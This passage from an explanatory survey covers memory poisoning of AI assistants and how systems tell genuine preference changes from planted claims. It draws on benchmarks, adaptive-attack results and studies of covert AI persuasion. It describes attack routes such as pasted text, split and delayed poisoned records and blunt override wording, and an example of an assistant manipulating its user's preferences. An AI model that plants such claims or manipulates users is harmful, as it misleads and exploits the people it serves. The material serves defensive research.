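| Chat, old belief not confirmed recently | 40% | 10% | +30 |
| Document, old belief confirmed recently | 10% | 50% | −40 |
| Document, old belief not confirmed recently | 20% | 30% | −10 |

Some planted claims arrive in the chat because Ana pastes in text that somebody else wrote.

The *total variation distance* between genuine and planted claims is the sum of the positive differences. Here it is 20 + 30 = 50 percentage points, or 0.5. The negative differences add up to the same amount because each column totals 100%. A distance of 0 means the assistant sees no difference between genuine and planted claims, and a distance of 1 means they never look alike.

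The limit follows in three steps:

1. The false rejection rate is 1 minus the share of genuine changes that the rule accepts. The two error rates therefore add up to 1 − (share of genuine changes accepted − share of planted claims accepted).
2. Each combination that the rule accepts adds its own difference to the amount in brackets.
3. That amount is largest when the rule accepts every combination with a positive difference and rejects the others. It then equals the total variation distance.

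So for any rule:

false acceptance rate + false rejection rate ≥ 1 − total variation distance

In the example, the best rule is to believe the chat and reject documents. It accepts 20% of planted claims and rejects 30% of genuine changes, so its error rates add up to 50%. If the assistant also believed documents when Ana hadn't confirmed the old belief recently, it would reject only 10% of genuine changes but accept 50% of planted claims, raising the total to 60%. Deciding at random doesn't lower the total either, because accepting a combination half the time changes the total by only half as much as always accepting that combination.

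A more capable model that knew only the same two facts would face the same limit. If a forger imitated genuine changes perfectly, the distance would be 0 and the error rates would add up to at least 100%, which is no better than believing statements at random.

### What more history can add

Now suppose the assistant also checks whether Ana had been asking about Bristol before the statement arrived. This splits the last row of the table in two:

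| Document, old belief not confirmed recently | Share of genuine changes | Share of planted claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana had been asking about Bristol | 18% | 5% | +13 |
| Ana had not been asking about Bristol | 2% | 25% | −23 |

The distance rises from 0.5 to 0.63, so the lowest possible total of the two error rates falls from 50% to 37%. The assistant can now believe some documents it previously had to reject.

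Extra information can't make the best possible rule worse, because the assistant can always ignore it. But it helps only if it splits a combination into parts where the best decisions differ. If planted claims had been more common in both of the new rows, the assistant would have rejected both, just as before.

Hossain and colleagues sorted statements into 32 groups by channel and by the time since the user last confirmed the old belief. They then tested whether the rest of the history pointed towards genuine change for some statements in a group and towards tampering for others. It did in 12 of the groups.

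This guarantee covers only the best possible rule. A real system has to learn from examples which parts of the history matter, and it may learn patterns that hold only in those examples. A system with more inputs can therefore do worse than a simple rule.

### What the limit leaves open about an unknown attacker

The assistant needs to know how planted claims are distributed to find the best rule, but attackers don't reveal this. Suppose that half of all genuine changes reach the assistant through the chat and half by email. One forger plants every claim in the chat, and another uses only email. If the assistant knew which forger it faced, it could reject everything on that forger's channel. It would then reject 50% of genuine changes and accept no planted claims, for a total error of 50%. If it doesn't know, no rule guarantees a total below 100%. For example, believing only the chat gives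 a total of 50% against the email forger but 150% against the chat forger.

Hossain and colleagues also state a limit for the worst case, which is 1 minus the smallest distance that any feasible attacker could achieve. As in the example, an assistant that must choose its rule before it knows the attacker may be unable to get its errors that low. Hossain and colleagues also don't know this smallest distance, because all their estimates concern one simulated attacker, and a better one could make the distance smaller.

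Reading the user's history is also guaranteed to help only against a particular attacker. If an attacker can imitate the channel, the timing and the user's history, reading that history may not help the assistant. This limit doesn't apply to an assistant that asks the user, because the answer gives it new information.

### Estimates of the distance

Hossain and colleagues made 480 pairs of simulated conversations to estimate the distance. In each pair, one conversation contained a planted claim and the other a genuine change, matched on topic, kind of old belief and position in the conversation.

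| What the rule can use | Total variation distance | Lowest possible total of the two errors |
|---|---|---|
| Channel and elapsed time | About 0.335 | About 0.665 |
| Full history | At least 0.614 | 0.386 or less |

For channel and elapsed time, they counted how often each of the 32 groups occurred among genuine and planted claims, as in the invented table. The 95% confidence interval for the distance is 0.298 to 0.371.

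The rule that trusts only the user's own channel accepted 20.8% of the planted claims and rejected 45.6% of the genuine changes. These two error rates add up to 0.665, which matches the estimated limit to four decimal places. No rule that used only channel and elapsed time could have had a lower total on these conversations. Hossain and colleagues do not call the rule optimal in general, because their data are also compatible with a total up to 0.037 above the limit.

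Full histories are too varied to count in this way, so they trained a separate neural network to tell genuine histories from planted ones. On 96 pairs it hadn't seen, its average accuracy across the two kinds was 83.5%, and they are 95% confident that its true accuracy is at least 80.7%. If a classifier's average accuracy is *A*, its two error rates add up to 2(1 − *A*), so the distance must be at least 2*A* − 1. Using 80.7% for *A* gives a lower bound of 0.614.

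History therefore seems to contain much information that channel and timing leave out. But a language model wrote these conversations from instructions that specified which claims were genuine. The network may have learned to recognise traces of those instructions, which Ana's real messages would not contain.

### The D-PREFGUARD test

Hossain and colleagues compared complete agents on their own benchmark, D-PREFGUARD. It has 480 simulated users with five conversations each, and each conversation has 12 to 20 turns. The five conversations test different things:

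- The user's preferences stay the same.
- A preference changes suddenly or gradually, switches back and forth, or differs between settings.
- Sarcasm, typing errors or weak hints suggest a change that hasn't happened.
- An attacker plants a claim in a document, in a summary or in text that the user pastes into the chat.
- What the user wants conflicts with a safety rule.

The user profiles came from existing datasets about people's preferences, and language models wrote the conversations. The test used 480 conversations from 96 users, written by a different model than the training conversations. They included 132 genuine changes and 192 attempts to plant a claim.

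The table gives the results for five agents. The Transformer is a neural network that Hossain and colleagues trained on the same labelled examples as CAPTURE, but it writes to an ordinary memory without CAPTURE's three layers.

| Agent | Genuine changes followed in replies | Attacks that changed a reply | Genuine changes available in memory | Planted claims available in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
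| Recency | 85.7% | 51.6% | 93.8% | 69.0% |
| Supersession | 81.5% | 34.8% | 87.4% | 48.1% |
| User's channel only | 74.1% | 20.0% | 78.9% | 27.5% |
| Transformer | 82.1% | 15.9% | – | – |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 11.5% | 88.2% | 18.8% |

The last two columns are closer to the false acceptance and false rejection rates, which concern what an agent believes. CAPTURE let 18.8% of planted claims into usable memory, but some of them never affected a reply. These figures can't be compared with the 0.665 limit, because the planted claims and genuine changes here weren't matched in pairs.

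CAPTURE and the Transformer both followed more genuine changes than the channel rule and let fewer attacks succeed. Much of this improvement came from training on labelled examples of genuine changes and attacks, since the Transformer achieved most of the gain in genuine changes followed and about half of the reduction in successful attacks. CAPTURE's attack success rate was 4.4 percentage points lower than the Transformer's. On 720 statements that people labelled independently, the two systems chose the right action about equally often, so CAPTURE's advantage probably comes from how it stores beliefs.

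History worked best alongside channel information. Attacks on CAPTURE succeeded 22 percentage points more often without the component that reads the history, and 14 points more often without channel information.

### Text that the user pastes

The averages hide large differences between the routes an attacker can use. The table shows how often each kind of attack changed a reply.

| Where the planted claim was | Recency | User's channel only | CAPTURE |
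|---|---|---|---|
| A document | 56.8% | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| A summary | 48.7% | 11.6% | 10.0% |
| Text the user pasted | 49.2% | 43.6% | 17.5% |

The channel rule did slightly better than CAPTURE on documents but much worse on pasted text. If Ana copies a passage from a web page into the chat, the assistant receives it through the channel it trusts most, even though she wrote none of it. CAPTURE can still detect that the passage doesn't fit her history, but pasted text accounted for about half of the successful attacks on CAPTURE.

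These results depend on how common each kind of attack is. D-PREFGUARD has equal numbers of each, and nobody knows the proportions in practice. If nearly all planted claims arrived in documents, the channel rule would be slightly safer than CAPTURE, but it would still miss more genuine changes.

An interface could also help by recording which parts of a message the user pasted. The assistant could then treat the pasted passage as a document and Ana's own comment on it as her statement. This wouldn't cover text that she retyped or agreed with, but it would give the assistant a distinction that is lost when D-PREFGUARD applies a single label to everything in the user's channel.

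### Attackers who adapt

The attacks in the main comparison were fixed in advance, but Hossain and colleagues also simulated an attacker who has a copy of CAPTURE's trained model. For each planted claim, the attacker writes 32 paraphrases, tries them on the copy and sends the one most likely to get CAPTURE to accept the claim. The attacker can't see what the real system has stored about the user.

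| Agent | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | Attacks by outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency | 51.6% | Not tested | 50.4% |
| Supersession | 34.8% | 37.2% | 37.1% |
| User's channel only | 20.0% | 22.1% | 26.3% |
| Transformer | 15.9% | 27.9% | 22.5% |
| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 24.7% | 18.3% |

When the attacker adapted, its success rate against CAPTURE more than doubled. CAPTURE then did slightly worse than the channel rule, though the difference is too small to be statistically reliable (*p* = 0.29). In terms of the limit, the attacker found wording that makes planted claims more like genuine ones. Rewording hardly affects the channel rule, which depends only on the channel.

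But the test was easier on the channel rule than a real attacker would be, because the simulated attacker could change only the wording of a claim, not its channel or timing. An attacker who wanted to defeat the rule would try to get Ana to paste the claim into the chat, where even the fixed attacks succeeded 43.6% of the time. Adaptive attacks through pasted text succeeded 38.1% of the time against CAPTURE. So neither defence is safe against pasted text, though persuading Ana to paste a particular sentence takes more effort than putting it on a web page.

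For the last column, twelve people from outside the project, including security and language-model researchers, wrote 240 attacks. They knew only that the target was an assistant that remembered its user. CAPTURE still had the lowest rate of successful attacks, but its rate was higher than for the project's own attacks.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, also found that attacks succeed more often when adapted to a particular memory system. They planted one instruction in a tool's output and tracked its effects on later tasks, across 155 sequences of sessions and five memory systems. All five systems were vulnerable. When a language model refined the planted text using feedback from test runs, attack success rose by about 2% to 31%, depending on the system. *MemoryDojo* doesn't test whether these systems accept genuine changes, so a system that stored nothing would appear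 perfectly secure.

*SAFE-Mem* (2026) suggests that an attacker gains less when the agent judges whether a change is genuine by something the attacker can't rewrite. The system records who made each statement and treats a document's claims only as a description of what the document contains. The researchers rewrote attacks to forge the user's signature, to ask the assistant to remember something, or to appear harmless, but none of these changes gave a document more authority. When they paired real requests to remember something with an attack, the system honoured 90–94% of the requests and none of the attacks. But honest news from other people, such as a landlord's email, gains no authority either.

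### Genuine changes that users only hint at

The program that generated D-PREFGUARD's conversations also supplied the labels for training CAPTURE, so CAPTURE may have learned patterns specific to that program. Hossain and colleagues therefore tested it, without further training, on data from other sources.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulates six months of conversation for each of 360 users. Sometimes a life event changes what a user wants, and the user mentions the event without stating the new preference. In one example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and then prefers direct advice. For each of 4,245 questions, a model must choose which of five replies suits the user now. If the preference has changed, one of the wrong replies suits the old preference.

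Li and colleagues tested 25 models on the full histories, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, chose the right answer 52.8% of the time. When the models were wrong, all 25 picked the outdated preference more often than if their errors had been spread evenly among the wrong answers. The questions are hard partly because the researchers kept only those that five models had answered wrongly without the history. But people could usually follow the changes. When three annotators saw the old preference and the conversation about the event, their majority answer was right for 52 of 60 items.

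On a smaller test of 200 questions, two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, answered 28.5% and 63.5% correctly. They did no better when Li and colleagues removed all the irrelevant conversations, so the length of the history wasn't the main difficulty. But adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 22 percentage points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11, compared with their scores on the shortened history.

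A plain statement of the change helped these models most, but it is also the easiest evidence to forge, which is awkward for an assistant that must resist tampering. Indirect evidence, such as weeks of questions about schools and buses in Bristol, would be harder to fake, but the models made poor use of it.

HorizonBench has no planted claims, so it can only test whether CAPTURE follows genuine changes. Hossain and colleagues used two scores of their own rather than Li and colleagues' accuracy measure. On revising beliefs, CAPTURE scored 0.78 and the recency rule 0.79. On resolving contradictions, CAPTURE scored 0.72, the supersession agent 0.65 and the recency rule 0.58. CAPTURE's caution therefore didn't reduce its performance much on unfamiliar data, but the recency rule can follow changes just as well when there are no planted claims.

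Li and colleagues also studied how real preferences change. Over 13 weeks, 160 people named events they had planned. They rated six preferences that each event might affect, once before the event and again two weeks later. The researchers counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. This happened after 17.5% of the 470 events they could compare. So even when an assistant correctly learns that Ana has a new job, it has only weak evidence that her preferences have changed.

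### Real histories with planted claims

Hossain and colleagues also collected conversations from 40 people, who each used an assistant for four to six sessions over two to three weeks. At the end of each session, the participants reviewed the preferences that the software had extracted and marked each one as genuine, temporary, limited to one setting or wrong. The researchers later replayed these histories to each agent and inserted six attacks into each person's history. The participants never saw the attacks.

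| Agent | Attacks that succeeded | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recency | 43% | 35–51% |
| Supersession | 28% | 20–36% |
| Transformer | 17% | 11–24% |
| User's channel only | 15% | 9–22% |
| CAPTURE | 12% | 7–18% |

CAPTURE again had the lowest rate, but its advantage over the channel rule was small and the intervals overlapped widely. The replay also helped CAPTURE by answering its questions with the answers participants had already given, so nobody misread a question or approved a false claim by mistake.

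The people in this test were real, but the researchers wrote the attacks. HorizonBench, which another group made, contains no attacks. The study never tests CAPTURE on real changes and independently written attacks together, as an assistant would face in use. Few people's lives change much in the two or three weeks the replay covers, so it also gives little evidence about events such as a move to another city.

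### A rival benchmark for both errors

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Accept Changes, Reject Attacks*, test the same ability with different data. They accept an answer only if it is correct and the memory records behind it include all the necessary evidence, with none of it out of date or poisoned.

The researchers compared existing memory systems with a small language model that managed memory without special training. They then fine-tuned the same model on 400 conversations made by inserting changes, attacks and ordinary remarks into a single conversation.

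| Memory manager | Score on ordinary questions | Score on changed facts | Score under attack | Attacks that reached the records used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, not fine-tuned | 40.6% | 9.0% | 5.0% | 92.2% |
| Mem0 | 42.4% | 7.0% | 2.1% | 70.2% |
| A-MEM | 50.3% | 11.2% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Small model, fine-tuned | 57.3% | 28.5% | 34.0% | 59.6% |

Fine-tuning improved all three scores at once, including for two other small models. None of the existing systems improved all three. A-MemGuard, a defence that discards suspicious memories, raised the score under attack to 21.3% but lowered the score on ordinary questions to 33.3%.

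This supports D-PREFGUARD's finding that training on both genuine changes and attacks can reduce both kinds of error, so existing systems are some way from the theoretical limit. But the test included only 47 attacks, and the fine-tuned model still used poisoned records in 59.6% of them. The attacks also inserted false general knowledge rather than false claims about a user, and they didn't adapt to the defence.

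Zhao and colleagues also count a change as genuine only when people report it about themselves. Their training examples include pairs in which either the person concerned or someone else reports the same change, which may teach a model to ignore honest reports from other people. On a separate test where later facts replaced earlier ones without anyone reporting a change, the fine-tuned model scored 28%, compared with 76% for Mem0.

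### Claims that become harmful later

How well an assistant can tell genuine change from tampering depends on what it knows when it decides, and a planted claim may look harmless at first. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemPoison* with 1,227 attacks on ten language models. Some attacks put the whole falsehood in one record. Others divided it among several innocent-looking records, or planted an instruction that took effect only in a particular situation, such as writing a monthly report.

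One defence compared each new record with what was already in memory. It cut the success rate of single-record attacks from 45% to 5%, but attacks split across several records still succeeded 23% of the time and delayed attacks 28%. An assistant that checks each statement only when it arrives cannot notice how several fit together. It could catch more of these attacks by checking again before it acts.

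The same defence shows why a low rate of successful attacks can mislead. It treats a new record as riskier if the record contradicts an existing one or contains words such as "update", "replace" or "switch", which people also use to report genuine changes. If Ana wrote "please update my address and replace Leeds with Bristol", she would trigger several of these warnings. The agents' accuracy without attacks hardly fell, from 94.4% to 93.7%, but those tests used only the original background information, which the defence always accepted, so they couldn't measure how many genuine updates it would reject.

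In a separate test of genuine updates, Gao and colleagues included a control that rejected every new record. Under this control, the agents answered only 2.2% of questions correctly, because each question depended on the update.

### What the wording of a claim reveals

Models seem to rely heavily on the tone of a planted claim. In Motwani's test of six models, about half of the planted items used blunt phrases like "ignore the earlier setting", and the rest just stated the false detail. The table leaves out Llama, which saved everything, and combines the results for the other five models.

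| What the document contained | Share saved to memory |
|---|---|
| Blunt planted item | 12% |
| Plain planted item | 53% |
| Legitimate detail | 83% |

The models rejected 17% of the legitimate details. Adding the share of planted details they accepted gives a combined error of 29% for blunt attacks and 70% for plain ones. These totals are rough because the legitimate and planted items weren't matched by topic. Still, much of the models' apparent skill at spotting tampering seems to come from recognizing blunt instructions, which a competent forger would avoid by writing a plain statement such as "Ana's new address is in Bristol".

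Dash and colleagues similarly describe planted entries that look like ordinary facts or policies as semantically indistinguishable from legitimate ones. They recommend restricting what an agent may store and from which sources, because the text alone doesn't give the agent enough information to tell the two apart.

Motwani also tested software that enforced such restrictions. The software could not tell which details were forged, but no planted item succeeded unless a simulated user approved it by mistake. Each legitimate detail from an outside document also required an exchange with the user, so even when there were no attacks, the models completed only 86% of requests correctly without involving the user.

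### False alarms when nobody is attacking

Most of what an assistant reads about its user is harmless, so even a low false alarm rate can affect many conversations. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four defences on ordinary, attack-free conversations. Simple checks for suspicious phrases and for the speaker's identity never blocked anything, although the identity check had no reason to block any message because every message counted as the user's. A language model that screened each message before storage blocked 0.4% of them.

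Another defence asked the same model to judge each stored memory when the agent retrieved it. It withheld 2.2% of the memories it judged, and at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. A reviewer who didn't know which memories the model had withheld found a good reason to withhold the memory in only 2 of 50 sampled cases. The model was given a short extracted sentence without the original message or the question, while the message screen was given the whole message and the speaker's name. The message screen also used different instructions, so the missing context may not explain the whole difference.

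Bhowmik found no measurable loss of accuracy from any of the defences, perhaps because the agent retrieved ten memories for each question and could often answer from the others when one was withheld. But an assistant might have stored Ana's new address only once. If it withholds that memory when she orders a parcel, the parcel will go to her old address in Leeds.

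## Whether the user's own word settles the matter

An assistant that can't tell whether Ana has moved to Bristol can ask her. Her answer gives it new evidence, so it is no longer bound by the limit on the two error rates, which applies to even the best rule for judging the evidence it already had. But asking interrupts her, and her answer may be wrong.

### When a question is worth asking

Hossain and colleagues prove a condition for when an agent should ask. Let *e* be the chance that the agent's best decision without asking is wrong, κ the cost of a question, and ε the chance that the answer is wrong. The agent should ask when:

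*e* > κ + ε

κ is measured on a scale where a wrong decision is a loss of 1, so a κ of 0.05 means that twenty questions are as bad as one wrong decision. The proof compares three options. If the probability that someone planted the claim is *z*, believing the claim has an expected loss of *z* and rejecting it has an expected loss of 1 − *z*. Asking and then following the answer has an expected loss of κ + ε, whatever *z* is. The agent takes the option with the lowest expected loss.

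Suppose κ and ε are both 0.05. The agent should then ask whenever its chance of deciding wrongly exceeds 0.10.

| Probability that the claim is planted | Chance of a wrong decision without asking | Cost of asking | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.04 | 0.10 | Believe the claim |
| 15% | 0.15 | 0.10 | Ask |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.10 | Ask |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.10 | Ask |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.10 | Reject the claim |

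This version of the rule assumes that believing a forgery is exactly as bad as rejecting a genuine change.

CAPTURE asks when the probabilities it gives to its six possible actions are spread widely enough, without calculating *e*. Hossain and colleagues set the threshold to allow at most one question in twelve turns, and in their test CAPTURE asked in 7.8% of turns. The benchmark's labels called for a question at 79% of the points where it asked one (precision 0.79), and it missed 30% of the points where it should have asked (recall 0.70). In a separate breakdown of its decisions, it quarantined 15% of the claims it should have asked about and wrote 13% into its store without asking.

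The questions reduced both kinds of error. Without them, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 11.5% to 16.5%, and the share of genuine changes that CAPTURE followed fell from 83.5% to 79.9%. When an agent asks also matters. Hossain and colleagues gave the supersession system a similar number of questions, but its precision was only 0.56 and its recall 0.47. Successful attacks on it fell only from 34.8% to 30.5%, and it followed barely more genuine changes than before.

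They also estimated the two quantities in the formula. The penalty for delaying a reply by one turn was 0.094, and 8% of the answers were wrong, which adds up to 0.174. If half the contradicting claims were planted, the best rule that used only channel and timing would be wrong about 33% of the time, so an agent with that rule would do better to ask every time. But the neural network that read the full history was wrong only 16.5% of the time. An agent that accurate would do slightly worse by always asking than by never asking, and should ask only in doubtful cases. These comparisons are rough, because the measured penalty may not be on the same scale as the one in the theorem.

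The answers to these questions came from the simulated user's true preferences, so the 8% is weak evidence of how often real people would answer wrongly.

### What can go wrong with the answer

Someone who sends an assistant forty messages a day would get about three questions a day at CAPTURE's rate. The formula penalizes every question equally, but people probably find the hundredth more annoying than the first and give it less attention.

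An assistant can ask less often by waiting until the answer matters. *Operative Contexts*, an ICML 2026 paper, distinguishes everything an agent has stored from the information that guides its behaviour in a task, and argues that agents need to work out which conflicts to raise before they act. Ana's assistant could keep both addresses on record and ask only when she next orders a parcel. It would never have to ask about contradictions that don't affect what it does. But it can't wait if it will have to act when she can't answer, such as while she is asleep or on a flight.

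Users may also approve a claim without reading it. The formula assumes that a user's answers are equally likely to be wrong whether the claim is genuine or planted, and Hossain and colleagues note that their proof fails otherwise. Suppose Ana says yes to 98% of genuine changes but also to 40% of planted claims, because she is busy and the question looks routine. The assistant thinks there is an 80% chance that a claim is planted. If it rejected the claim without asking, it would be wrong 20% of the time. If it interrupted her to ask and did what she said, it would be wrong 32% of the time.

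The assistant could instead treat her answer as evidence, using the odds formula for witnesses. She is only 2.45 times as likely to say yes if the change is genuine as if the claim was planted (0.98 divided by 0.40). A yes therefore lowers the probability that the claim is planted from 80% to 62%, and the assistant should still reject it. It would also reject the claim if she said no, so asking her doesn't affect the decision.

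The wording of the question can help. Ana may carelessly say yes to "Have you moved to 14 Park Street, Bristol?", but if the agent asks "Where should I send this?", she has to supply the address herself, and she is unlikely to type a forger's address by accident.

None of this helps if someone else is using Ana's account, because the question then goes to the forger. Hossain and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that an attacker can't impersonate the user or corrupt the answer. An assistant can't rely on that assumption for anything important. It could send the question to another device or to an email address that Ana registered long ago, but this takes more of her time and fails if the forger also controls that device or address.

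The argument for asking is also partly circular, as Hossain and colleagues acknowledge. They count a change as genuine only if the user's preference has really changed and the user either expresses the change at the time or confirms it later. When the agent asks the user about a change, it is requesting that confirmation, so the assumption that answers are usually right is close to true by definition. They conclude that their theorem shows how asking a question changes what an agent can achieve, but not how accurate real answers are.

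This matters little for Ana's address, because whether she lives in Bristol doesn't depend on what she tells her assistant. It matters more for her tastes, because the assistant may have only her other answers to check an answer against. Her answers can differ even when nothing has happened in between. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Each person attended three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six of the choices came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same choice 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard.

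If Ana's answers about her preferences were that unstable, ε would be 0.06–0.20. With a question cost of 0.05, the assistant should ask only if its chance of deciding wrongly exceeded 0.11–0.25. Choosing between patients is harder than choosing between long and short answers, so Ana's ε is probably at the lower end of its range. Keswani and colleagues also found that some participants took fewer factors into account as the sessions went on, so a person's latest answer isn't always their most considered one.

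### What people know about themselves

Philosophers call the special weight of a person's word about their own mind *first-person authority*. Winokur (2021), in *Knowing and Expressing Ourselves*, describes it roughly as being owed special deference when you describe your current mental states. If Ana says she is bored, it would be odd to reply that she isn't.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), most philosophers think that people know their own minds in a way nobody else can, and more securely than they know the world around them. Others think a person's authority about their own mind comes from a social convention of treating people as authorities on themselves. Either way, the authority covers mental states such as beliefs, desires and feelings, but not where someone lives or what illness they have, though they may be an excellent witness to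 both.

| What Ana says | How far her word settles it |
|---|---|
| "I want a short answer" | Almost completely |
| "I prefer short answers these days" | Largely, though she may be generalising from one bad day |
| "I live in Bristol" | She is the best witness, but records could show otherwise |
| "I hardly ever order takeaways" | Her order history is better evidence |
| "I have coeliac disease" | It depends on whether a doctor has diagnosed it |
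| "I prefer short answers because I'm a manager now" | The preference is hers to state, but she may be wrong about the cause |

The last row reflects a finding by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their studies, people said they preferred one product for its quality, although all the products were identical. The product's position had apparently influenced their choice. Wilson later accepted that such results concern the unconscious causes of a choice and don't show that people are wrong about what they currently think or want.

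An assistant that keeps the reasons for its beliefs should record Ana's statement that she prefers short answers as a separate justification from her new job. If it stores the job as the only reason to believe she has that preference, it will drop the belief when she leaves the job.

People can also be wrong about their lasting attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kate, whose therapist has convinced her that she distrusts her mother, although she actually trusts her. In another example, Katherine stands by her son's crib and finds herself thinking "have another". She has to work out whether she really wants another child or is only daydreaming, perhaps by imagining a newborn in her arms and noticing how she feels. Ana may have to do something similar if her assistant asks whether she has stopped liking city life.

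Asking may even create the preference. Someone who is asked whether they expect a third world war will usually think about world politics, and may form a belief they didn't have before. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that preferences can form this way too, and that they depend on how a question frames the options. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the odds are the same. They conclude that asking about a preference affects how it forms. "Would you like shorter answers from now on?" could therefore produce a yes from someone who had never thought about it. The assistant can store the answer as what Ana wants now, but it shouldn't conclude from it that an earlier statement of the same preference in an email was genuine.

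Some philosophers see this more as part of what gives a person's word its authority than as a defect. Lawlor argues in *Elusive reasons* that what people say about their own attitudes is authoritative partly because it reliably expresses attitudes that govern their later choices. When Ana says she is giving up meat, she is partly making a decision, so last week's chicken orders don't prove her wrong. The assistant should start suggesting vegetarian recipes.

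Ana also has a say in what her assistant does, even where she has no special authority about the facts. If she says she has coeliac disease, the assistant can't know that she is right, but it can leave gluten out of her recipes because she is entitled to choose what she eats. It could store one belief that she says she has the disease and another that she wants to avoid gluten. It needs better evidence for the diagnosis only if something else, such as a medical form, depends on it.

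### When someone else caused the change

Someone who can't get a false claim about Ana into her assistant's memory could try to make the claim true by persuading her. If a company convinces her that she wants its more expensive broadband, she will say so sincerely, in her own chat, and confirm it if asked. The assistant's belief about her will be correct, and its source won't look suspicious. The assistant could also do the persuading, on behalf of whoever controls it.

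In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured how much an assistant can change its users' views without their noticing. The 3,160 American participants first used a custom-built chatbot for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some used a version instructed to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

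| Form of persuasion | Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Covert, over eight weeks | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| Open, in one conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The effect of the covert persuasion was barely distinguishable from zero, mainly because the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the persuasive version had had a conversation that mentioned it. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% never had such a conversation.

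The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of open persuasion, because the researchers measured it straight after the conversation. In a separate test of people paid to discuss social media with a persuasive chatbot, the effect fell from 0.168 to 0.101 standard deviations within three weeks. Basic income rarely comes up, but people constantly ask assistants what to buy, eat or watch, so an assistant would have far more chances to influence Ana's choice of broadband than her views on welfare policy. The study doesn't show how well it would influence such purchases.

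If an assistant has changed what its user wants, it isn't obvious which preference it should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes an imaginary user, Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. In a second version, the assistant was trained to maximise her future satisfaction and has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her. It soothes her until she is content with her diet, an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the first request.

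Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose whose preferences count. The table shows five of them.

| Whose preferences the system serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user's at the start | It holds users to views they have good reason to give up |
| The user's at each moment | It gains by changing users into people who are easier to please |
| The user's at the end | It can ignore every objection the user had along the way |
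| Those the user would have had without the system | It can't help users improve on what they would have become anyway |
| Every version of the user's, with the system acting only if each would prefer that to inaction | It may never be able to act |

They illustrate the second row with Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. Showing him the first one scores −100 by his current standards. Each one after that scores +100 by his new standards, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. A system that serves his initial preferences wouldn't show him any. But if he were already a conspiracy theorist at the start, that system would keep him one, and draw him back in if he began to lose interest.

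All eight choices either allow influence people would object to or are too cautious to be much use. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the mathematics can't show which influence is legitimate, because the same numbers could describe a different story in which the influence looks good.

One answer is that Ana's current endorsement is enough. Almost everything she wants has causes outside her, including her parents, her friends and advertising, and nobody thinks her preferences are less hers for that. An assistant that checked the origin of each preference would be patronising, and it would favour her past self over her present one. The assistant's record is also supposed to describe her as she is, and she now wants the expensive broadband.

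The other answer is that how the change came about also matters. Otherwise, an assistant could justify any influence that the user ends up endorsing, and Alice and Bob both end up endorsing what happened to them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that, besides getting what they appear to want, people should have real options, understand the consequences, be able to refuse, and remain able to revise their aims. Similarly, Kanwal and Tran want people to endorse, on reflection, any changes in their values, and they want limits on manipulation.

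Such standards are hard to apply to a particular person. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) includes instructions for judging whether an AI system has distorted someone's values in a conversation. Signs of distortion include users later saying that the system "talked" them into a moral position, or resenting that they deferred to it. Without explicit evidence that the system caused the change, the judge must answer "no" or "unknown". This avoids treating every change of mind as manipulation, but it detects only influence that the user comes to regret, so it would miss Alice, who is content.

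A more direct approach would compare what Ana wants now with what she would have wanted without the assistant, which is how Carroll and colleagues define influence. But nobody can observe what one person would have wanted. Velez and colleagues could estimate their chatbot's effect only because they had a comparison group that used an ordinary chatbot, and their result is an average that doesn't show which participants the chatbot persuaded. A developer could run the same kind of comparison to find out whether its assistant is shifting users' preferences, but the assistant can't do this for Ana alone.

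The two answers conflict less if the assistant separates what it believes from what it does. It should believe that Ana wants the expensive broadband, because she does. If she came to want it after weeks of the assistant's suggestions, the assistant can record that along with her earlier preference, and remind her of that preference before she signs a long contract. Alice's assistant could likewise mention her first request before it orders the fast food. The user still decides, and the assistant must record its own suggestions as well as the user's statements. If a friend or a newspaper changed the user's mind, the assistant has much less reason to bring up the earlier preference.

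### Letting users see and correct the store

Questions are also limited because the assistant asks only about claims it already doubts, so a forgery it confidently believes never prompts one. If Ana could read the assistant's beliefs about her whenever it suited her, she might spot the forgery at once.

She would probably find things she hadn't expected. Dash and colleagues found that 28% of the memory entries in the ChatGPT histories they studied contained personal data as European data protection law defines it, and 52% contained psychological insights about the person. There were about 26 entries per person, few enough to read in a couple of minutes, though a store that grows for years will be much longer. They also propose a tool that warns users, before anything is stored, when a message is likely to lead to a sensitive inference, and suggests another wording.

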